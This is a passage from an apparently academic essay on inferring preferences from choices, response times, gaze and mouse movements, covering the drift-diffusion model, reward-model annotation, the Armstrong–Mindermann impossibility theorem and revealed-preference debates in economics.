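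Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked how 24 people read pairs of responses in a laboratory, and found that reading patterns differed between preferred and rejected responses. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, worked outside the laboratory, using webcams and mouse positions to track 59 crowdworkers as they asked language models about topics of their choice. In 695 cases, the workers compared two responses side by side.

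The researchers trained models to predict which response a worker preferred, then used the predictions to train eight small language models. Another language model scored the small models' responses from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Information used | Preferences predicted correctly | Gain in response score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze and text length | 61% | 0.11 |
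| Mouse and text length | 63% | 0.35 |
| Gaze, mouse and text length | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

Mouse movements were the most useful record, partly because workers had to scroll through long responses, and the scrolling showed how far they had read. Gaze helped more with short responses. The 64 per cent is probably too high, because Chang and colleagues selected the 50 most useful measurements using the same answers they later tested on. Without this selection, accuracy was 61 per cent.

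Predicted preferences improved the language models more than the workers' actual preferences did. Chang and colleagues point out that the training method could give more weight to confident predictions, while it treated all stated preferences alike. If this explains the difference, part of the benefit came from knowing which labels to trust.

Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, looked directly for signs of doubt. Thirty people each compared 60 pairs of AI-generated images and rated their confidence. Gaze predicted the choice with 68 per cent accuracy, even without the last look, but predicting confidence is more useful because a developer already knows the choice. The number of times people switched between the images distinguished confident from less confident choices with 66 per cent accuracy,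 compared with 58 per cent for response time and 55 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. The gap between switching and response time is smaller on a measure that doesn't depend on a particular cut-off, at 0.70 for switching and 0.66 for response time, where 0.5 is chance.

None of these studies uses gaze to correct for partial attention, as the aDDM does. Chang and colleagues treat longer reading as a sign of liking, but attention also depended on the layout, since workers read the response on the left faster than the one on the right. A worker who stops halfway through a response may dislike it, or may reject it because they didn't reach the useful part. Both rejections count equally against the response when a reward model is trained to predict the label. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart by moving the useful part to the beginning and seeing whether the choice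 changes.

### What changes when the work is annotation

The experiments behind the drift-diffusion model (DDM) mostly involve choices that take a few seconds. Labelers may need much longer just to read. At 240 words a minute, two responses of 200 words each take 100 seconds. If the next pair is 10 per cent longer, the recorded response time grows by 10 seconds even if the preference is equally strong. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant for images, but that it may depend on the content of a text. They report that their loss is not very sensitive to errors in the assumed non-decision time. With long texts, however, these errors could exceed the decision time itself.

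The method for averaging over labelers is especially sensitive to such delays because it estimates the boundary from the fastest answers. With 5,000 answers and the value of λ that Echenique and colleagues use, leaving 0.1 seconds of non-decision time in every record would add about 1.1 to the estimated boundary, compared with a true boundary of 1.25 in their simulations. They discuss how to adjust for non-decision time, but it is hard to imagine an adjustment accurate to within a tenth of a second when people are reading paragraphs. Labelers also form opinions as they read, so there may be no clear moment when reading ends and deciding begins.

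Distraction affects some methods more than others. Suppose a labeler makes 20 similar comparisons, spending ten seconds on each except one, which takes five minutes because of a phone call. The mean time rises from 10 to 24.5 seconds, so a method that divides by the mean would estimate the preference at about 40 per cent of its true strength. In ResponseRank, the interruption only moves one comparison to the bottom of its group. The developers of the question-choosing method warn that attention varies in crowdsourced work, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable times. Chang and colleagues excluded 24 of their 83 workers after checking gaze records and written summaries, and some of those who remained still barely read the responses.

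Fast errors are a more serious problem than slow ones. Suppose a labeler instantly picks a fluent response without noticing that it contains a false statement. The Bradley–Terry model treats this as one wrong label, but ResponseRank ranks it among the labeler's strongest preferences. In the averaging method, with a boundary of 1, a choice made after 0.2 seconds counts about 25 times as much as one made after one second. If many labelers make the same mistake, a reward model trained with response times will learn that people strongly prefer the false response. Measuring confidence would not help, because these labelers are sure of their answers.

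Developers could check for this by including some pairs where experts have established which response is better. If fast answers to these pairs are no more accurate than slow ones, developers should not give faster labels more weight. The check would not work for matters of taste, such as tone, where there is no right answer.

Most developers could not yet apply these methods to the data they have. Echenique and colleagues report that standard preference data sets for language models do not include response times, although recording them would take little effort. MultiPref is an exception, but its times include more than the time spent making the choice. A useful data set would record when each response appeared, when the labeler reached the end of it, and when the labeler chose, before any further questions.

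Better records also reveal more about the labelers. To compare each person's response times only with their own, researchers must link that person's answers, at least until the comparisons have been ranked. The averaging method avoids this by assuming that everyone is equally cautious. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, kept no video and removed worker identities from the data they released. They warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. Mouse tracking is the more immediate concern, because it requires no camera and was more useful than eye tracking in their study.

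## Do process data escape the impossibility result or only move it?

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem knows what a person would do in every possible situation, but not how long the person would think or where they would look. Methods that use response times or gaze add this information, but the theorem still applies because its proof works equally well when response times and gaze count as part of the behaviour. The observer still has to make an assumption, which must now cover how preferences produce response times and gaze as well as choices, and researchers can test parts of it.

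### Times and looks as further behaviour

In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a policy lists only the action taken in each state. The following definitions extend theirs to process data, which they do not discuss. An *extended policy* also lists the process data that accompany each action, such as a response time and a sequence of looks. If behaviour varies between occasions, the extended policy lists the probability of each combination of action and process data. An *extended planner* takes a reward function and returns an extended policy.

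The theorem then carries over, so for every extended policy and every reward function, some extended planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof again uses the planner that returns the observed actions, times and looks regardless of the rewards. The sign-flipped pair also still produces the policy, because negating the reward function and having the planner negate it again leaves every output unchanged. The greedy pair does too if rewards can apply to times and looks as well as actions. Under that pair, someone who deliberated for a minute and chose badly wanted both the deliberation and the bad choice.

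Without further assumptions, process data don't exclude even one of the accounts that fitted the choices. We can extend any planner that reproduces the observed choices by attaching the observed time to each one. Suppose the chess player who makes the winning move in position A and misses it in position B takes five seconds in A and a minute in B. The minute in B fits the ordinary account, in which the player searched for a win and failed to find it. It also fits the sign-flipped account, in which the player searched for a way to avoid winning and never noticed the winning move.

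Favoring simpler pairs doesn't help here either. The earlier argument about program length also applies to extended policies, so the indifferent pair is still among the simplest.

### Which way does the evidence push?

The drift-diffusion model (DDM) rules out most of these odd accounts by fixing how utility differences produce choices and response times. But it also makes an easily overlooked assumption about direction.

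Let u be the utility of snack x minus the utility of snack y, and let k be processing efficiency. The balance of evidence in favour of x after t seconds is

W = kut + B,

where B is the noise. Now suppose that the person's preference is the reverse, so the utility difference is −u, and that evidence pushes toward the worse option, so efficiency is −k. The product (−k)(−u) equals ku, so W follows the same process. With the same boundary, it reaches x's side or y's side with the same probabilities and at the same times. The joint distribution of choices and response times is therefore identical.

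Person A, who chose one snack 73 per cent of the time and took 0.92 seconds on average, could therefore like that snack more than the other, or less by the same amount. Decision times alone would not even show which way the evidence moved, because drift rates of 0.5 and −0.5 produce the same distribution of times when neither snack has a head start. Decision times help to show how fast the evidence moves and choices show its direction, but concluding that it moves towards the snack Person A likes more requires an assumption.

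Gaze data don't show whether a person chooses what they value more or what they value less. In the attentional model, the drift rate while someone looks left is d(V_left − θV_right). Reversing the signs of d and both values leaves this rate unchanged, and the same is true when the person looks right. In a random utility model, if we reverse all the utilities and assume the person chooses the lower total, response times stay the same because they depend only on the size of the difference.

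Konovalov and Krajbich inferred the direction of a preference from response times alone. Bob chose faster after the delayed payment increased, which suggested that he was leaning toward waiting. This inference assumes that a larger payment makes waiting more attractive. If Bob disliked money, the same change in speed would mean that he had been leaning against waiting.

A less extreme version of the problem is common, and it doesn't require the implausible assumption that people pursue the snacks they like least. Suppose the drift rate is ku + e, where e is a push toward x that doesn't depend on what the person wants. The table gives five accounts of person B, whose drift rate was 0.25 and whose boundary was 2. The last column shows what the drift rate would be under each account if an experimenter added a bonus worth 0.1 units of utility to x and the boundary stayed the same.

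| Account of B | Efficiency k | Push e | Utility difference u | Drift rate | Drift rate with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly prefers x | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Prefers x more, but finds the snacks hard to compare | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Prefers y, but overrates x | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Prefers y, and evidence pushes toward the worse snack | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
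| Chooses without regard to preference | 0 | 0.25 | Any | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without the bonus, all five accounts predict that B chooses x 73 per cent of the time and takes 3.70 seconds on average. The bonus separates most of them, provided B wants the money and takes it fully into account. If B chooses x more often with the bonus, that rules out the last two accounts, which correspond to the sign-flipped and indifferent pairs. But the bonus can't separate the first account from the third, in which B makes a systematic error. Köszegi and Rabin's example of Fiona, an investor who believes in the gambler's fallacy, raises the same problem.

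One mild assumption about money rules out the strangest accounts. People may also misjudge what they are choosing, which is a more ordinary problem and requires a different method, such as comparing their beliefs with known odds.

### Source code without labels

Response times and gaze are still outputs, and looking inside the person might reveal more. Armstrong has considered how much an observer could learn from complete access to an agent's workings, and distinguishes three levels of knowledge. *Black-box* knowledge covers what the agent does in response to any input. *White-box* knowledge also covers the algorithm that produces this behaviour. It is like a program's source code with every name replaced by a random string, so an observer can see that one module calls another but not what either is for. *Structured white-box* knowledge adds the labels, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and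 "action selector".

Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and Armstrong accepts that simplicity is a good guide for choosing among them. Process data can also help, because two algorithms that make the same choices may take different amounts of time. But Armstrong argues that neither simplicity nor observation can determine which parts of an algorithm are preferences and which are computational limits.

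His example is a diagram in which observations feed into two modules, beliefs and preferences, and both feed into an action selector. Swapping the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" does not change the diagram's shape. One can also shrink both modules until they only pass information along and put everything else in the action selector, which gives almost exactly the indifferent planner.

To exclude such labellings, an observer needs *structural assumptions* about what a preference has to be like. Armstrong suggests that preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and that sudden changes in preferences tend to accompany personal crises. Each assumption excludes some labellings, but the observer has to add it explicitly, much as a programmer gives a learning system labelled examples, because more observation only improves knowledge of the algorithm.

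The head start that Lopez-Persem and colleagues inferred from response times illustrates the difference between the last two levels. If they are right, the head start is part of the process, but whether it is a bias or a sensible use of past experience is a matter of labelling.

One objection to Armstrong is that preferences may be something an observer calculates from many parts of the algorithm, rather than one of the parts, just as a car's fuel economy is not one of its components. Armstrong agrees that preferences are an interpretation of an agent, but thinks they could still be a natural one. If preferences are an interpretation, researchers who look for a single parameter or brain area that represents them may be looking for the wrong kind of thing.

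A more optimistic reply is that useful descriptions tend to have separate parts, and that one of these parts may turn out to be preferences. A program that reuses routines is usually shorter than one that repeats them. When two hockey teams change ends after the first period, an observer who has described each team's skills separately from the net it is attacking needs to change only the net, while a list of the players' movements would have to be redone. Similarly, knowing what people want helps us predict how they will change their plans when they learn something new.

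Armstrong answers that the division giving the shortest description need not be the one between preferences and biases. That division may seem obvious to people only because they are used to interpreting one another. He treats the matter as an empirical question. In the optimistic case, a few structural assumptions would be enough to determine the rest. In the pessimistic case, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for even many examples to separate them.

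The hockey argument works well against the indifferent planner. Even if that planner is as simple as any other, it has to contain a program for the team's behaviour, and an observer could look inside that program for a part that works like an objective. But the argument fails against the sign-flipped account, in which the team wants to concede goals and always does the opposite of what it wants. That account is just as easy to describe, and it also needs only one change when the teams change ends.

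### Models that can fit anything

Mathematical psychologists have had a similar argument about the models themselves. Researchers often let the drift rate vary from one trial to the next, for example because attention wanders or some items are easier to remember. In *Unfalsifiability and Mutual Translatability of Major Modeling Schemes for Choice Reaction Time*, Jones and Dzhafarov (2014) proved that if this variation can take any form, both the DDM and the linear ballistic accumulator can match any pattern of choices and response times exactly.

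The reason is easiest to see when there is no noise within a trial, so evidence grows at a constant rate and reaches a boundary of 1 after 1/rate seconds. Suppose someone chooses x after one second on 20 per cent of trials, x after two seconds on 50 per cent, and y after four seconds on 30 per cent. A model fits these data perfectly if the rate is 1 toward x on 20 per cent of trials, 0.5 toward x on 50 per cent, and 0.25 toward y on the rest. Rates can be chosen in the same way to fit any other data. For the diffusion model, the noise within a trial must also be allowed to be as small as one likes.

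Jones and Dzhafarov conclude that the models' predictions come from the assumed shape of the variation, usually a normal distribution, which researchers had treated as a technical detail. Assuming that each experimental manipulation changes only certain parameters doesn't help much. The only such assumption that restricts the models is that telling people to be fast or accurate leaves the drift rate unchanged, and Jones and Dzhafarov consider that questionable. Dutilh and colleagues faced the same question when they rescored their experts' answers on the assumption that careful students had also concentrated harder.

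As its title indicates, the comment *The Diffusion Model Is Not a Deterministic Growth Model* (Smith, Ratcliff and McKoon, 2014) objects to treating the diffusion model as one in which evidence grows without noise. Another comment, *The falsifiability of actual decision-making models* (2014), calls the result unsurprising because any model can fit any data if its parameters can have arbitrarily flexible distributions. It says this is why nobody had proposed such a model in more than half a century of research. It also rejects the conclusion that existing models succeed because of their distributional assumptions.

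The critics are right that the published models can fail. Hellmann and Pachur found data on gambles that the DDM fitted poorly. But a model that can fail may still be too flexible to identify the source of variation in the data. Jones (2021), in *Flexibility of Evidence-Accumulation Models under Practical Constraints*, kept substantial noise within trials, required the distribution of drift rates to have a single peak, and assumed that instructions about speed do not affect that distribution. Even so, in simulations based on real data, variation in the drift rate could closely imitate variation in the starting point. Researchers had thought starting-point variation was essential for fitting such data, but under these constraints they can't tell whether it exists.

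The evidence for a head start is similarly ambiguous. Suppose someone has a boundary of 1 and no head start, and their drift rate toward the default is 2 on a quarter of trials and 0 on the rest. When the drift rate is 2, they choose the default 98 per cent of the time and take 0.48 seconds on average. When it is 0, they choose the default half the time and take one second on average. Fast choices therefore favour the default more than slow ones do, but a head start would also produce this pattern. To infer a head start from it, researchers must limit how the drift rate can vary.

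In the two impossibility results, an unrestricted planner and an unrestricted distribution of drift rates can each fit any data, but restrictions on them achieve different things. Once researchers specify a distribution of drift rates, data can show that the resulting model is wrong. If they specify that evidence pushes toward the better option, no choices or response times can show that this is wrong, because the reversed model makes the same predictions. Careful experimental design can help with the drift-rate problem, and *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence Accumulation Modeling* (Boag et al., 2025) emphasises matching the task closely to the model's assumptions.

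### Is there a preference behind the choices?

If two accounts of a person predict the same choices, perhaps there is no further fact about which one is right. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) take roughly this position in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, and Caplin and Dean were answering their objection to non-choice data. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, read Gul and Pesendorfer as also holding that a theory's content is only what it implies about choices, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some objective.

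If a theory's content is only what it implies about choices, the ordinary and sign-flipped accounts are the same theory, and the impossibility result is no more worrying than the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Process data are then irrelevant to economics, though they may still interest psychologists. A review on Econlib (2006) grants that Gul and Pesendorfer's argument has a sensible basis, since results in one field can't contradict results in another if the two are about entirely different things. But the reviewer objects that they come close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

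Dietrich and List defend *mentalism*, the view that preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons, which physicists also can't observe directly. They argue that Gul and Pesendorfer confuse the evidence for a theory with its content. Archaeologists, for example, use broken pots as evidence for theories about how people lived. The evidence available to a science can also change, as better microscopes and particle detectors have repeatedly made new things observable. Dietrich and List see no reason for economists to exclude what people say or what happens in their bodies and brains as evidence.

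They see the mind as a higher level of description than the brain and think Gul and Pesendorfer are right to resist reducing one to the other, so they do not conclude that economists should replace preferences with brain processes. Mentalism therefore allows process data as evidence about preferences but does not imply that any measurement reveals them directly.

Dietrich and List also argue that when two theories fit all the evidence, one can look for new evidence that separates them, and if none could exist, one has to ask whether there is any fact to discover. Their example is the standard utility function for choices under risk. Choices determine it only up to adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number, so they do not show whether one outcome has twice the utility of another, and most economists consider that question meaningless.

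The word "positive" matters because multiplying by a negative number would reverse every preference. The standard theory excludes this only by assuming that people choose what has more utility. Few people would call the difference between wanting to win and wanting to lose meaningless. Dietrich and List recommend accepting what the best-confirmed and simplest theory implies about things nobody can observe. That is a good reason to believe that preferences exist, but it helps less in determining their direction, because a theory that reverses every preference and assumes people choose what has less utility fits as well and is hardly more complicated.

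Process data can matter even if statements about preferences are only statements about choices. Clarke (2016), in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, defends the view that economists use preferences as shorthand for patterns of choice, including choices in circumstances that never arise. But Clarke denies that only choice data can be evidence about those patterns. An eye-tracking record, for example, might help predict what a shopper would choose if the shelves were rearranged. *How mindless is standard economics really?* goes further, arguing that standard economics already relies on non-choice evidence because its theories have content that no general choice procedure can reveal.

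Clarke's definition implies that someone weakly prefers x to y if there is at least one circumstance in which they would choose x when y was available. Person A sometimes chooses each snack, so under this definition A weakly prefers each to the other and is indifferent, even if some of those choices are mistakes. Avoiding this result requires specifying which circumstances count.

### Discarding only misinformed choices

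*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge what is good for people from their choices without assuming a hidden utility function. The method gives process data a limited role. Option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person chooses x in some conditions and y in others, for example depending on which is the default, the criterion leaves the two unranked.

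This can leave a great deal unranked, so Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard choices made by someone who misunderstood the options. People can misunderstand their options because they attended to only a few, forgot relevant facts, predicted the consequences wrongly or were slow to learn from experience. Bernheim and Rangel welcome evidence from psychology and neuroscience for identifying such misunderstandings.

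In their example, someone chooses x when they hear both options described, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or an eye doctor certifies the person is blind, we should rely on the choice of x. We could conclude the same from a brain scan that showed damage to the visual system. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. We discount that choice because the visitors don't notice the traffic coming from the right, and look instead at what they do when they notice it.

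On this approach, a *mistake* is a choice made under bad conditions that conflicts with what the person chooses under better ones. Process data can help show that the conditions were bad, but only another choice can show what the person should have had. For example, an eye tracker might show that a shopper never looked at one of two snacks. An analyst could then ignore the choice, but could not replace it with a corrected preference calculated from the attentional model.

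The bargaining experiment fits this approach well. Some players never opened the boxes they needed to work out the best offer, so an analyst could set their offers aside and look at what they offered after training. This would not presume that they had made a mistake, because a player who wanted an equal split could still propose one after learning how little the other side would accept. By contrast, Hutcherson and colleagues' estimate that 49 per cent of generous choices were errors comes from a fitted model and does not show that the men misunderstood the payments. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would therefore not discard those choices on that basis alone.

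The criterion is so cautious that, applied literally to noisy choices, it leaves a pair unranked if an attentive person chooses the worse snack even once. An analyst could instead rank the options by how often the person chooses each. But Bernheim and Rangel point out that frequency depends on how one counts situations, and that people may decide best under conditions that seldom occur. The DDM and the test of Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can rank many such pairs, but they require stronger assumptions about noise.

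*Behavioral Welfare Economics* lists as an advantage of the approach that it avoids "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about people's underlying objectives. The approach takes choice itself as the guide to welfare, so it does avoid the question of which way the evidence pushes. But this is also an assumption, and it would badly serve a well-informed person who wanted to lose. The approach also can't detect an error that a person makes under all conditions, because none of the person's other choices contradicts it.

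Judgments about what counts as a good condition also remain. In Bernheim and Rangel's framework, hunger affects what is good for a person, but the way a choice is presented does not. Bernheim and Rangel also consider someone who makes one choice in advance and the opposite choice when the moment comes, much like the woman in Köszegi and Rabin's childbirth example. They say that choices alone can't show which of the two to trust, and they are willing to leave the options unranked. Process data would help if they showed that the person had overlooked something on one occasion. If the person was well informed both times, it is hard to see how more process data could show which choice to respect.

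### Which assumptions can researchers test?

The structural assumptions behind these methods differ in how far evidence can support them.

| Assumption | Possible test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choices and times follow the DDM | Compare the full distribution of times with the model's predictions | Whether a model with different variation between trials fits equally well |
| Instructions to be careful change only the boundary | Give the instructions in a task whose difficulty is known | Whether people also concentrate harder |
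| Looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it | Control where people look | How large the effect is when people look freely |
| Larger utility differences produce faster choices | Use options with known payoffs | Whether the same holds for options with unknown values |
| Errors average to zero | Use tasks with a right answer | Whether the same holds where only the chooser knows the answer |
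| Evidence pushes toward the better option | Add money to one option | Whether the person wants the money |
| Choices made under certain conditions deserve respect | None | The whole assumption |

The first three assumptions concern the decision process. Researchers can test them without knowing what anyone wants, because they can observe or control instructions, gaze, choices and response times. The tests are imperfect, but better experiments can improve them.

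The next three assumptions connect the process to a preference. To test them, researchers need a case in which they already know what the person wants, and they usually create one by paying for correct answers or particular outcomes. This requires assuming that people prefer more money to less, and Köszegi and Rabin are right that this assumption is very weak. It is also enough to determine the direction of preferences throughout a model if the same planner handles both money and snacks.

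That last condition is harder to check. Suppose someone regularly pays a dollar extra to get snack x instead of y. On a sign-flipped account that applies only to food, this person likes y more and correctly counts the dollar as a loss, but treats y's better taste as a reason not to choose it. This would be a strange way to choose, but the choice and its timing do not rule it out. Something similar happens when a buyer pays extra for a product because of a false belief about it. An experimenter can correct the belief and see whether the person still pays, but needs to know which belief to correct.
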